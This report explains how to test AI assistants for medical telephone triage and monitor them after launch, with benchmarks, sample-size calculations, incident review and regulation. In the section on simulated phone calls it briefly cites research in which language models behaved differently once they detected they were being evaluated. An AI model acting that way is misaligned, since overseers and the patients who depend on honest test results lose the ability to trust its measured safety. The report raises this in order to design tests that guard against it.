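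More recent models still miss emergencies described in writing. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. With only 50 questions, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 3% to 19%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the models reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they missed an emergency, so their confidence ratings gave no warning of these errors.

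In *AcuityBench* (2026), all 12 models undertriaged more and overtriaged less in conversation than in a question-and-answer format. Claude Opus 4.7's undertriage rose from 7% to 25%. Some of the difference may come from scoring free text, as in the ChatGPT Health retest, but a builder should assume that an exam-style score is too optimistic.

Every system in these tests worked in text. The results may not hold for voice, since four models answered a typed account of a fall more safely than a spoken one.

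### Simulated conversations

In a simulated conversation, a language model usually plays the patient and reveals facts only when the assistant asks. Written cases can't test whether the assistant will ask for the facts it needs, and many models lack this skill. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed cases to 11 models in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the models' responses did so, even with instructions to be brief, safe and focused on action. Without those instructions, one chatbot answered a complaint of dizziness with self-care tips and a long list of emergency signs, which a caller would have to listen to before hearing its questions.

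Conversations about administrative tasks also need testing. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PATIENTAGENTBENCH*, had simulated patients ask ten models for things such as appointments and prescriptions. Triage was acceptable in 32% of conversations with the weakest models and 88% with the strongest. The agents often carried out the request without asking about symptoms, which is the main danger in an assistant that only does intake.

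Verily's test of its own text assistant is a good model for builders, although the assistant failed. Patwardhan and colleagues generated the 772 cases from a published book of telephone triage protocols and froze the assistant's version before testing. Up to five doctors judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice, and their most common answer became the reference. The doctors saw the full written case as well as the conversation, so the reference answer could account for dangers the assistant had failed to ask about.

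| Error | Cases | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case undertriaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 5% |
| Non-urgent case told to manage at home | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 15% |
| Overtriage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 30% |

To pass, the assistant needed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate to be below the limit. For urgent cases, the upper end was 9.8%. With 406 cases, the assistant could have missed at most about 11 (2.7%) and still passed. Comparing only the observed rate with the limit is a much weaker test.

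Most of the misses by Verily's assistant were in cases where the doctors disagreed. It missed 3 of the 312 cases (1%) that all the doctors considered urgent, and 25 of the other 94 urgent cases (27%). Some of those 94 patients may not have needed urgent care. But callers most need good triage in difficult cases, and a vendor who reports only the cases with full agreement leaves out most of the misses. The severity of the misses matters too. The assistant sent 27 of the 28 missed patients to a non-urgent appointment and only one to self-care.

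### A free system against a rule-structured one

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) propose SAFE-Triage, a testing framework that combines clinicians' ratings, automated measures and simulation. They used it to compare a language model that triages freely with a system that adds rules. The largest part of the comparison used hospital records of 10,030 emergency visits, so it was closer to a written test than to a conversation. They treated the hospital's rating, on a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent, as the correct answer.

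| | Free system | Rule-structured system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level right | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients rated two or more levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Same level when run 20 times | 85% | 100% |

The fifth row shows the rule-structured system's most worrying result. When the free system underrated the sickest patients, it almost always put them at level 2, where they would still get care quickly. The rule-structured system put nearly half of them at level 3 or lower.

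This seems to contradict the test of ALLMTS, in which following a guideline greatly improved a model's accuracy. But the guideline's publisher wrote that test's cases, which favoured the rules. Here the free system had the advantage of a newer model, GPT-5.2, while the rule-structured system did most of its text processing with GPT-4o. Neither study shows whether rules in general make triage safer. To find out whether its own rules help, a builder should run the same model with and without them on cases that an independent group wrote.

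The rule-structured system's perfect consistency is little comfort, because it also gave the same wrong level every time.

Clinicians rated 40 conversations and summaries from each system. Both systems scored lowest on whether they had asked enough questions. A language model also scored the same outputs, but its scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians' (about 0.19 on average), so a builder can't leave this assessment to an automated judge.

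One weakness of simulated patients is that they may be unusually easy for a language model to talk to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested on eye problems, came from the same family as the model that played the patients.

### The same models with real people

A randomised study by Bean and colleagues shows how much testing with simulated patients can miss. Members of the public were given a medical scenario and asked to consult a chatbot about it. The model gave accurate advice when it worked alone, but its accuracy dropped dramatically when people supplied the information (Ranji, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). After the conversation, only 43% of participants chose the right next step and about a third identified the condition (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

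The failures arose partly because people left out facts or misread the answers, and partly because the models gave too much weight to single terms and responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without that phrase, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay at home, although the condition was life-threatening.

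OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. That may be true, but a better model still can't use a fact that the caller never mentions. Bean told Riddle that people don't know what they're supposed to tell the model. A voice assistant with a list of required questions is more likely to get those facts than a chatbot that waits for the user to explain, but only a test with people can show whether it does.

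The study also suggests asking each simulated caller what they would do after the call, which most tests leave out. If the answer is wrong, the tester should count the call as a failure, even when the assistant's record is right.

### Simulated phone calls

Simulated callers exposed the poor questioning at the Dutch out-of-hours centres, and a builder can test an assistant the same way. Testers learn a case, ring from their own phones and reveal each fact only if the assistant asks for it. They should be as varied as the listeners in the wording test. Some should call about somebody else, and some with a television on or a child in the room.

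The assistant should have no way of detecting the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research in which language models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. Test callers should therefore use their own words instead of reading a tidy case aloud, and the software should receive no label marking the call as a test. The clinicians who take handovers shouldn't know which calls are simulated either. One person at the service has to know, so that no ambulance leaves for an invented patient. That person should also stop the test if real callers begin to wait.

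Someone who knows the case then listens to the recording and checks four things:

- whether the assistant asked for the discriminating answer
- whether it recorded the answer correctly
- whether the disposition was right
- whether it gave all of the required safety-netting advice

If the assistant recommends the right level of care without asking the necessary question, the call counts as a failure, because the assistant was right by luck. The line's own staff should take the same calls for comparison.

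### What a vendor's half a million test calls can show

Some vendors offer evidence on a scale no hospital could match. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe a voice agent made by their own company, Hippocratic AI. They report more than 500,000 test calls with over 7,000 licensed clinicians, more than 10 million real patient calls, and a clinical safety score of 99.9%.

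The test calls were simulations involving clinicians. A clinician playing a patient knows which facts matter and how to describe them, knowledge that Bean's participants lacked. Half a million such calls can expose many software faults, but they are weak evidence of how the agent handles a frightened caller who leaves out the key symptom.

The real calls are a different kind of evidence because they include uses such as monitoring a chronic disease, preparing patients for procedures and explaining test results. The patient and purpose are usually known before such calls, and emergencies are probably rare.

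An overall safety figure such as 99.9% can hide missed emergencies. If it means one unsafe call in 1,000, and only one caller in 1,000 has an emergency, the agent could be missing every emergency.

In audits of real conversations, the main model made errors about escalating to a human in 7.4% of cases, while the full system, which includes additional models that check the main one, did so in 0.07%. This is the paper's most useful result for a builder and a good reason to add independent checks. But the evidence comes from the developer, so a buyer should ask who judged the calls, how many contained an emergency and how many of those the agent missed.

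### Supervised calls after cataract surgery

Researchers have tested Dora, a voice assistant from the British company Ufonia, with real patients and independent checks. Dora phones people after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters. It uses a fixed set of sentences, and a classifier sorts each answer into a category. If an answer is unclear, Dora asks again, at most twice. If information is still missing, it refers the patient to a clinician.

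In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (2024), Meinert and colleagues tested the English version of Dora on 202 patients about three weeks after surgery at two British hospitals. An ophthalmologist listened live to every call and judged independently whether the patient needed a review. Against that judgment, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. It completed 195 of the calls without help and saved about £35 in staff costs per patient.

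The published figures imply that the ophthalmologists wanted to review 71 patients and that Dora flagged 67 of them, or 94%. When a clinician rang the other four back, none turned out to need a review. But of the 117 patients Dora would have discharged, 11 later had an unexpected change in their care, and the ophthalmologists would have discharged all 11 as well. The 94% therefore measures agreement with a doctor who heard the same call, and doesn't account for problems that neither could detect by phone.

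In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients and compared its calls with the care the patients received separately. Three of the seven authors worked for Ufonia.

| | One week after surgery | Four weeks after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A clinician's own phone call | An examination at the clinic |
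| Patients | 87 | 98 |
| Problems Dora missed | None | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | Not reported |
| Specificity | 42% | Not reported |

Dora's 100% sensitivity is based on flagging one patient, the only one of the 87 with a problem that needed a change of care, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. Dora also flagged 50 of the 86 patients who had no such problem.

Three of the four missed patients had no symptoms at four weeks, so even a perfect phone interviewer would have missed them. Doctors found inflammation in these patients with a microscope, and in one case a leftover fragment of the lens. The fourth patient had double vision that came from the other eye.

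Dora's apparent rate of false alarms depends heavily on which clinicians the researchers compared it with. Going by the published figures, a clinician who listened to recordings of the first week's calls flagged 44 of 100 patients. Clinicians who phoned the patients themselves found only one who needed a change of care. Those clinicians could ask follow-up questions to settle a doubt, whereas the listener could only note it. The listener and the clinicians who phoned also recorded somewhat different things, but a vendor who reports agreement with a listening clinician may still make an assistant's false alarms look much less frequent than they would be in practice.

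The recordings also showed a fault that was not visible in the overall results. Two patients said they had new floaters, but Dora failed to catch it. Following its protocol for unclear answers, Dora asked again. Both patients then said no, and Dora recorded that wrong answer in place of the right one. This did not cause Dora to miss any patient whom the listening clinician flagged, but in open triage the lost answer could be the important one. A builder should have a person listen to every call in which the assistant repeated a safety question.

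### Why follow-up is easier than open triage

Dora's designers knew which operation each patient had had and which complications to expect, so five topics covered most of the danger. Patients expected the call and spoke for themselves. The Dutch study also left out people with significant hearing or cognitive problems and people who couldn't speak Dutch. If Dora's assessment was uncertain, a clinician could call back later, and few of the possible complications would have been fatal before then.

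On an open triage line, the assistant first has to work out what the call is about, and the caller may be a daughter who is in a different room from the patient. The Dutch triage algorithm has 56 complaints to choose from, and a wrong choice leads to the wrong questions. Some callers need an ambulance within minutes. Dora's referral rule flagged more than half of well patients, and a rule that cautious could swamp the clinicians on a busy line.

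Dora's results support automated follow-up after a routine operation when a clinician is available and patients are examined for problems that cause no symptoms. They are weak evidence for open triage and don't show how an assistant that composes its own sentences would behave.

### How many emergencies a test needs

A test with one true problem can't establish sensitivity, and the number required is larger than many buyers expect. Suppose an assistant misses a share m of emergencies. The chance that it handles n emergencies without a miss is

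(1 − m)ⁿ

If an assistant misses a fraction m of emergencies, the chance that it misses none in a test of n emergencies is (1 − m)^n. To rule out a miss rate of m with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough emergencies to bring this chance down to 5% or less. That takes about 3/m emergencies when m is small, or 299 for a miss rate of 1%. If an assistant misses none of 300 emergencies, the tester can conclude only that its true miss rate is probably below about 1%. If 2% of callers have an emergency, finding 300 emergencies takes about 15,000 unselected calls.

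The required number rises if the assistant makes any mistakes.

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to rule out a 1% miss rate | Unselected calls at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 24,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,000 |

Even a good assistant will probably fail the smallest test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 200 has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 emergencies without a miss. With 628 emergencies and two misses allowed, its chance rises to 39%. A builder who expects to pass should plan the larger test and choose its size in advance, because adding calls after each failure until the result looks good would make the confidence limit meaningless.

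### Using paired cases to get there sooner

Testers can choose how often simulated callers present emergencies. If each of 299 emergencies is paired with a harmless case that is identical except for the answer that shows whether it is an emergency, the test takes about 600 calls instead of 15,000. At ten minutes each, 600 calls take 100 hours of callers' time. The harmless cases prevent an assistant from passing by sending everyone to hospital.

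The 299 emergencies have to be different from one another. Ringing with the same asthma case 299 times would mostly measure one case, much as the 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health test covered only two conditions. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of calls, k is the number of calls per case, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same case. If callers present 30 emergencies ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 300 calls give about as much information as 55 independent calls. If the assistant misses none of the emergencies, the tester could rule out a miss rate of about 5%, but not 1%.

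Test cases can vary by illness, by the symptom the caller mentions first and by who is calling. They should include emergencies that develop gradually, such as worsening asthma, as well as textbook ones.

An enriched test can't show how the assistant will do on the real mix of callers, so the tester has to recalculate the number of needless referrals using the actual share of dangerous cases on the line. More seriously, the test contains only dangers that somebody thought of. If no one writes a case in which a heart attack feels like stomach pain, the assistant can score 100% and still leave the 71-year-old at home. Even after a perfect score, the assistant therefore needs to be tested on real calls under supervision.

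At five minutes a call, listening live to 15,000 calls would take 1,250 hours, or most of a working year for one clinician. This is expensive, but a national line could afford it. A smaller line could collect the calls during an initial period of service when a clinician confirms all self-care advice. In either case, the service has to follow up the callers it advised to stay at home, because the ophthalmologists who listened to Dora's calls agreed with its discharge of all 11 patients who later needed a change of care.

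### Criteria for launch

A miss rate below 1% is a reasonable requirement only for emergencies with a clear red flag. Dutch nurses and their algorithm together missed 14% of strokes and similar emergencies, so even a human service can't be expected to meet that limit for every emergency. For less obvious emergencies, it is fairer to compare the assistant with the phone line's own staff on the same calls.

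These criteria are a proposal, and a service with different callers may need different numbers.

| Test | The assistant goes on only if |
|---|---|
| Written cases | It misses no textbook emergency |
| Simulated conversations | It asks for the discriminating answer in every paired case, and the upper confidence limit for urgent undertriage is below 5% |
| Simulated phone calls | It misses none of 299 different emergencies with a clear red flag, or passes the larger test chosen in advance |
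| The same phone calls, less obvious emergencies | Its sensitivity is at least as high as that of the line's own staff |
| Supervised real calls | Follow-up shows that callers left at home have a risk below the line's referral threshold, such as 2% |

At every stage, the assistant must also refer no more callers than the clinicians can handle. The tester should report results separately for older people, second-language speakers and people calling for someone else. The tester should also grade misses by severity, because Zhu and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on how large an error had to be before they counted it.

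The builder should freeze the whole system before the test, as Verily did. That includes the model, the prompt, the speech recognition and the voice. If any of these changes, the operator should repeat at least the simulated calls. The operator or an independent tester should also keep some of the cases hidden from the builder, because a builder who has seen every case can adjust the assistant to pass them without making it safer in other cases.

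## Monitoring live calls and learning from errors

Tests before launch cover only the dangers someone thought to script. An operator has to find the rest in live calls, but evidence of a mistake usually ends up outside the service.

### Why a service rarely hears about its misses

Suppose the 71-year-old's daughter gets self-care advice at 9 p.m. but drives him to hospital at midnight. The hospital treats his heart attack and has no reason to tell the advice line, which has recorded a completed call. If another caller gets the same poor questioning but has only indigestion, he recovers and nobody learns of the mistake.

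Low death rates are weak evidence that telephone triage is safe. Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and ‘best-fit’ framework synthesis of contributory factors*, quote an earlier study's explanation that if most callers have minor illnesses, few will die even when the triage is flawed.

Staff also leave many known errors unreported. *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of medical errors in Swedish healthcare are reported.

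### How the counting method changes the error rate

Published error rates depend heavily on how researchers looked for errors. The lowest figure below comes from Björkman and colleagues, who found 35 malpractice claims in eight years on a nurse line that takes about 5 million calls a year. Two others come from studies reviewed in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*. The Copenhagen figure comes from *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (2017), in which Gamst-Jensen and colleagues matched helpline calls to emergency and hospital records. Sexton and colleagues also used hospital records.

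| What counted as an error | Service | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| A malpractice claim | Swedish national nurse line | About 0.0001% |
| A recorded risk incident | A nurse line | 0.023% |
| Potential undertriage found in linked records | Copenhagen helpline | 0.035% |
| A low-urgency rating, then admission or a very urgent rating at hospital within 24 hours | Three English providers | 1.7% |
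| An error that could have threatened safety | An out-of-hours line | 22% |

The highest figure is more than 200,000 times the lowest. Differences in safety between the services can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Severity also varied. None of the incidents counted in the 0.023% figure had a critical outcome, and only 3% of calls to the out-of-hours line involved errors with potentially serious consequences.

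Even one study can produce several rates. The Copenhagen researchers found 939 calls and excluded 612 of them. The remaining 327 are 0.035% of all calls, but about 0.09% of the calls in which staff advised self-care or a visit to the family doctor.

A vendor's incident rate therefore means little unless the vendor explains how it looked for incidents. An operator that improves its monitoring should expect to find more incidents at first, and shouldn't treat the increase as proof that the assistant has got worse.

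### What researchers measure when they study safety

Poots and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of telephone triage in primary care and found no agreed definition of safety. Of these, 29 didn't define it. The most common approach, used in 15 studies, was to judge whether the advice was appropriate. Another 12 measured safety by whether callers followed the advice, which is a poor measure because a caller who follows wrong advice to stay at home counts as a success.

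The reviewers propose defining safety as appropriate, timely care that callers can act on and that prevents avoidable harm or deterioration. (Their text has "unavoidable", presumably by mistake.) An operator also needs a definition for judging a single call. One option is to count a miss whenever good questioning would have shown that the caller needed a more urgent disposition than the one given.

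The review also sorted the factors that studies linked to safety.

| Type of factor | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | 47 | Severe symptoms |
| Person taking the call | 39 | Whether they seek a second opinion when in doubt |
| Tools and technology | 35 | Malfunctioning software |
| Organisation | 30 | Staffing |
| Outside the service | 30 | Demand for care |
| The task itself | 28 | Complex problems |
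| Physical surroundings | 6 | Noise |

These numbers measure how often researchers wrote about each factor, not how often it caused harm. Noise may matter more than its count of six studies suggests, especially for speech recognition. Therefore, for every confirmed miss, an operator should record the background noise, the software version and the wait for a clinician, as well as what the caller and the assistant said.

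Only five of the 96 studies used data from real adverse events. Many health services have to investigate their incidents, so Poots and colleagues suspect that these organisations hold useful evidence they haven't published. Operators of voice assistants could avoid a similar gap in evidence by sharing anonymised accounts of their misses.

### What Swedish malpractice claims reveal

Swedish researchers Ernesater, Engström and colleagues (2014) studied some of these real incidents in *A comparison of calls subjected to a malpractice claim versus “normal calls”*. They analysed recordings of 26 calls that had led to malpractice claims and 26 ordinary calls about patients of similar age, the same sex and the same main symptom, and classified everything the nurses said.

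| Share of the nurse's utterances | Claim calls | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions about the medical problem | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| Signs of listening, such as "mm-hm" or "go on" | 15.9% | 28.8% |
| Agreement, such as "You're probably right" | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Checks that the nurse had understood the caller | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Checks that the caller had understood the advice | 0.4% | 0.3% |

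Callers gave more medical information in the ordinary calls than in the claim calls, although the ordinary calls were not longer on average. The nurses in the claim calls may have decided early that the problem was harmless, then asked narrow questions and reassured the caller. Reviewers of an assistant's calls could look for the same pattern, particularly reassurance given before the caller has answered all the safety questions.

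The fourth row is a reason not to use the number of read-backs as a measure of safety. Nurses checked their own understanding more often in the claim calls than in the ordinary calls, perhaps because the claim calls were more confusing. The comparison is also small, and the ordinary calls may have been better than average because call-centre managers helped to select them.

Björkman and colleagues used written investigations to compare claims from two periods. Investigators could list several causes for one case.

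| | 2003–2010 (33 cases) | 2011–2018 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 13 | 10 |
| More than one call to the line | 14 | 17 |
| Nurse failed to listen | 12 | 1 |
| Nurse did not follow or use the decision software | 7 | 18 |
| Service revised its guidelines or software | 13 | 5 |
| Nurse listened to their own calls afterwards | 0 | 16 |

A national authority investigated the earlier cases, but a 2011 law gave that job to the healthcare providers themselves. After the change, investigators more often blamed a nurse for departing from the software, and services less often revised the software or guidelines. Nurses may have learned to listen but stopped following the software, though an employer may also find it easier to blame a nurse than its own system.

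Claims also give a one-sided picture of nurses who overrule software. If a nurse overrules it and saves a patient, nobody files a claim. In the Dutch stroke study, nurses' changes halved the number of missed cases. These claims are therefore weak evidence that following the software strictly is safer.

An operator should have someone other than the vendor investigate serious misses, because a vendor could blame an unclear caller, much as an employer can blame a nurse.

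### Choosing which calls to review

Random review can reveal faults that nobody expected, but it finds few emergencies. An operator should therefore combine it with a second sample of calls that are more likely to contain a miss, such as those in which:

- the assistant repeated a safety question
- the caller rated their worry at 4 or 5
- the caller hung up after a worrying answer
- a clinician changed the disposition

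Combining the two samples without adjustment would exaggerate the error rate. Suppose a line takes 10,000 calls a week and marks 500 as higher risk. Reviewers listen to 250 of these and find 10 misses, then listen to 150 of the other 9,500 and find one. Misses make up 11 of the 400 reviewed calls, or 2.8%. But each higher-risk call stands for two calls and each of the others stands for about 63, so the estimate for the whole line is

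(10 × 2 + 1 × 63) / 10,000 = 0.83%

The single miss in the random sample accounts for three-quarters of this estimate, so one week's figure is very uncertain. The operator should combine several weeks of data before comparing versions of the assistant.

Reviewers should listen to the audio and score each call before they learn why the software selected it or what happened to the patient. If they know that the patient died, they may judge the same questions more harshly.

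### Following callers into hospital records

Hospital records can reveal triage misses that callers never report. Sexton and colleagues' study shows one way to find them, although it was a research project, not a live monitoring system. NHS England matched calls to hospital records using each patient's NHS number and date of birth. The table shows how many potentially undertriaged calls each of the study's two 24-hour hospital measures identified.

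| What happened at hospital | Calls |
|---|---|
| Staff rated the patient very urgent or higher on arrival | 493 |
| The hospital admitted the patient | 1,477 |
| Either or both | 1,725 |

An operator that used only the arrival rating would have missed 1,232 of these calls, and one that used only admissions would have missed 248. Together, the two measures identified about three calls a day across three providers over the 18-month study, few enough for a clinician to listen to every one.

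Someone needs to listen to these calls, because many will turn out not to be errors. Of the 1,477 admitted patients, 937 went home within a day, and 66 of those had planned admissions. Other patients may have got worse after reasonable advice.

A 24-hour limit makes it likely that the hospital visit concerns the same problem as the call, but it misses slower illnesses. Some studies reviewed by Poots and colleagues followed patients for 72 hours or counted deaths for up to 30 days. An operator could run the match every night and again after a week, and include death records because some patients die without reaching hospital.

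Data-sharing agreements can take a long time to arrange, so the operator should start arranging them before launch. Operators that can't get records, such as those running debt or legal advice lines, can phone a random sample of callers to ask what happened.

### Repeat calls, language and age

A second call about the same patient should trigger an alert. In the two Swedish studies of claims, 31 of the 68 cases involved more than one call, and some patients or relatives had called four times. Many people with harmless problems also call back, but the studies have no figures for them, so we can't tell from these claims how often a repeat call means danger.

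Passing any second call within 48 hours to a clinician is a reasonable rule, because the downside of this caution is fairly small. The software should match calls by patient, because a mother may ring first and a father later. The clinician should assess the patient afresh, since investigators found that in six of the 68 cases the nurse had failed to reconsider an earlier diagnosis.

The operator should also break down its results by age and language, using rates instead of raw counts. Many of the patients whom English clinicians potentially undertriaged were young children, but Sexton and colleagues found no association between age and potential undertriage after adjusting for symptoms and other factors.

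The study had no breakdown by language, so an operator may need to start recording each caller's language. Measuring a useful miss rate for a small group will take months. If 500 of 10,000 weekly callers are second-language speakers and 2% of those 500 have an emergency, the line will get about ten emergencies a week from this group. The operator can learn sooner from more frequent problems, such as abandoned calls and answers the assistant didn't understand. If these are much more common in one language, the operator should pass those callers to an interpreter or clinician without waiting for a missed emergency.

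### Retesting after every change

The operator has to repeat the simulated calls after every change to the assistant, so the contract should forbid the vendor from updating a component without notice. It should also let the operator return to the previous version.

A new version can then take a small share of real calls while clinicians check all its self-care advice. This limits the harm from a fault but can't prove the new version is safe. On a line with 1,000 calls a day, a 5% share is 50 calls. At the usual emergency rate of 2%, about one of those calls would be an emergency.

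Every confirmed miss should become a new pair of test cases, one dangerous and one harmless, so that a later update can't bring back the same fault unnoticed.

### One fault on every call

Human errors vary from person to person, as the large differences between English clinicians showed, but a fault in an assistant affects every caller with the same problem until somebody notices it.

Suppose an update accidentally removes the question about head injury from the protocol for vomiting children. The line takes ten such calls a day, and one child in 50 has a head injury that the parent won't mention unless asked. The assistant will wrongly advise home care for an injured child about once every five days. If hospital records reveal a third of these cases, the first alert will come after 15 days on average. By then, the assistant will have given this advice for about three injured children, and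 staff may dismiss a single alert as chance.

An automatic check of the call logs could find the fault on the first day, because the question would be missing from all ten calls, including the harmless ones. The operator should check every log for missing safety questions and for dispositions that don't follow from the recorded answers.

Log checks can't detect a misheard answer, because the log will look complete. To catch those errors, software can call the live line every hour as a scripted caller with a clear red-flag symptom. These calls need the same safeguards as other simulated calls.

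Uniform faults are easier to correct. When a nurse makes a mistake, a manager may have to retrain a whole team to prevent it from happening again. When an AI assistant has a fault, the operator can correct it for all callers at once, search past calls for it and ring back the people it affected.

### When to stop the assistant

The operator should decide before launch under what conditions it will stop the assistant, because when something goes wrong, the operator will be under pressure to keep the line running. These rules are a proposal, and the numbers would depend on the service.

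| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives self-care advice after a caller clearly reports a red flag | Stops self-care advice for that complaint immediately |
| A scripted red-flag call fails, and so does a repeat | Returns to the previous version, or passes all calls to clinicians |
| Confirmed misses reach six in a week on a line that usually has two | Requires a clinician to approve all self-care advice |
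| Logs or hospital data stop arriving for two days | Requires a clinician to approve all self-care advice |

The first rule would be too strict for a human service, where one nurse's mistake is weak evidence that other nurses will make it. An AI assistant may give the same wrong advice to the next caller who reports the same symptom.

The third rule allows for chance. If misses occur independently and average two a week, six or more will occur in about one week in 60. If the true rate triples, the rule has about a 55% chance of triggering each week, so it will usually detect the change within two weeks. A lower limit would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

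The fourth rule is needed because a week without any recorded misses may only mean that the data feed has failed.

A clinician on duty should have the authority to stop the assistant at any hour without asking the vendor. The line can stay open during a stop, with the assistant still sending callers with red flags to the ambulance service while clinicians take over self-care decisions. If the service no longer has enough clinicians to do this, managers will hesitate to stop the assistant. The operator should restart it only after finding the cause, correcting it and repeating the tests.

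### Medical device rules in the UK, EU and US

The manufacturer is usually legally responsible for the safety of the product, and the organisation that runs the line for the care it provides. A company that builds a triage assistant on a general-purpose language model is normally the manufacturer, because it gave the software its medical purpose.

The rules differ most in who must approve the product. In Britain, NHS Pathways is in the lowest class of medical device, for which manufacturers generally certify their own products. The British regulator has proposed moving some software into higher classes, so the maker of a new assistant shouldn't assume that it will also be in the lowest class. EU rules usually put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, where an independent assessor must approve it.

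The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians who can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover an assistant that advises callers directly. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its rules for low-risk products. It can also approve a plan for future changes, which could help a manufacturer that expects to update its model often.

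Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the regulator. In the US, they have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. The EU normally allows 15 days, or 10 after a death. These deadlines start only when the manufacturer learns of the incident, so a manufacturer that never finds out what happened to callers may have almost nothing to report.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act will require operators of systems classed as high-risk to monitor them, keep their logs and suspend their use if they appear to be dangerous. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, and the new dates depend on why a system is classed as high-risk.

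| Reason for high-risk status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| It is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes assessing emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent approval | 2 August 2028 |

According to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the second row covers most devices in Class IIa or above but not self-certified Class I devices. A Class I device can still be high-risk if it is used for emergency calls or emergency triage. A builder whose assistant might fit both rows should prepare for the earlier date.

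Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts a call-taker is high-risk, even if the call-taker makes the decision. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts would fit that description. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service would also be high-risk. Annex III does not cover software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, or software that only schedules medical appointments. An operator shouldn't rely on the scheduling exception if its intake assistant also ranks callers by urgency.

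The draft does not make clear whether an ordinary medical advice line is covered. It suggests interpreting "emergency calls" as requests for help made to official emergency centres, such as those that answer 112. That would probably exclude most calls to Sweden's nurse line. The list also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which could include an assistant that decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, but none of the examples is a general advice line. An assistant that triages medical problems will often be high-risk anyway, because it is a medical device in Class IIa or above.

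This part of the list does not cover an assistant that gives only debt or legal advice, even if its mistakes could do great harm. Such an assistant could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if it also assessed callers' creditworthiness. A domestic violence helpline's assistant would be covered if it decided which callers the police should reach first.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). An operator should therefore check the final text before relying on these examples.

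Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An operator that launches early to avoid the duties may lose the exemption the first time it replaces the language model.
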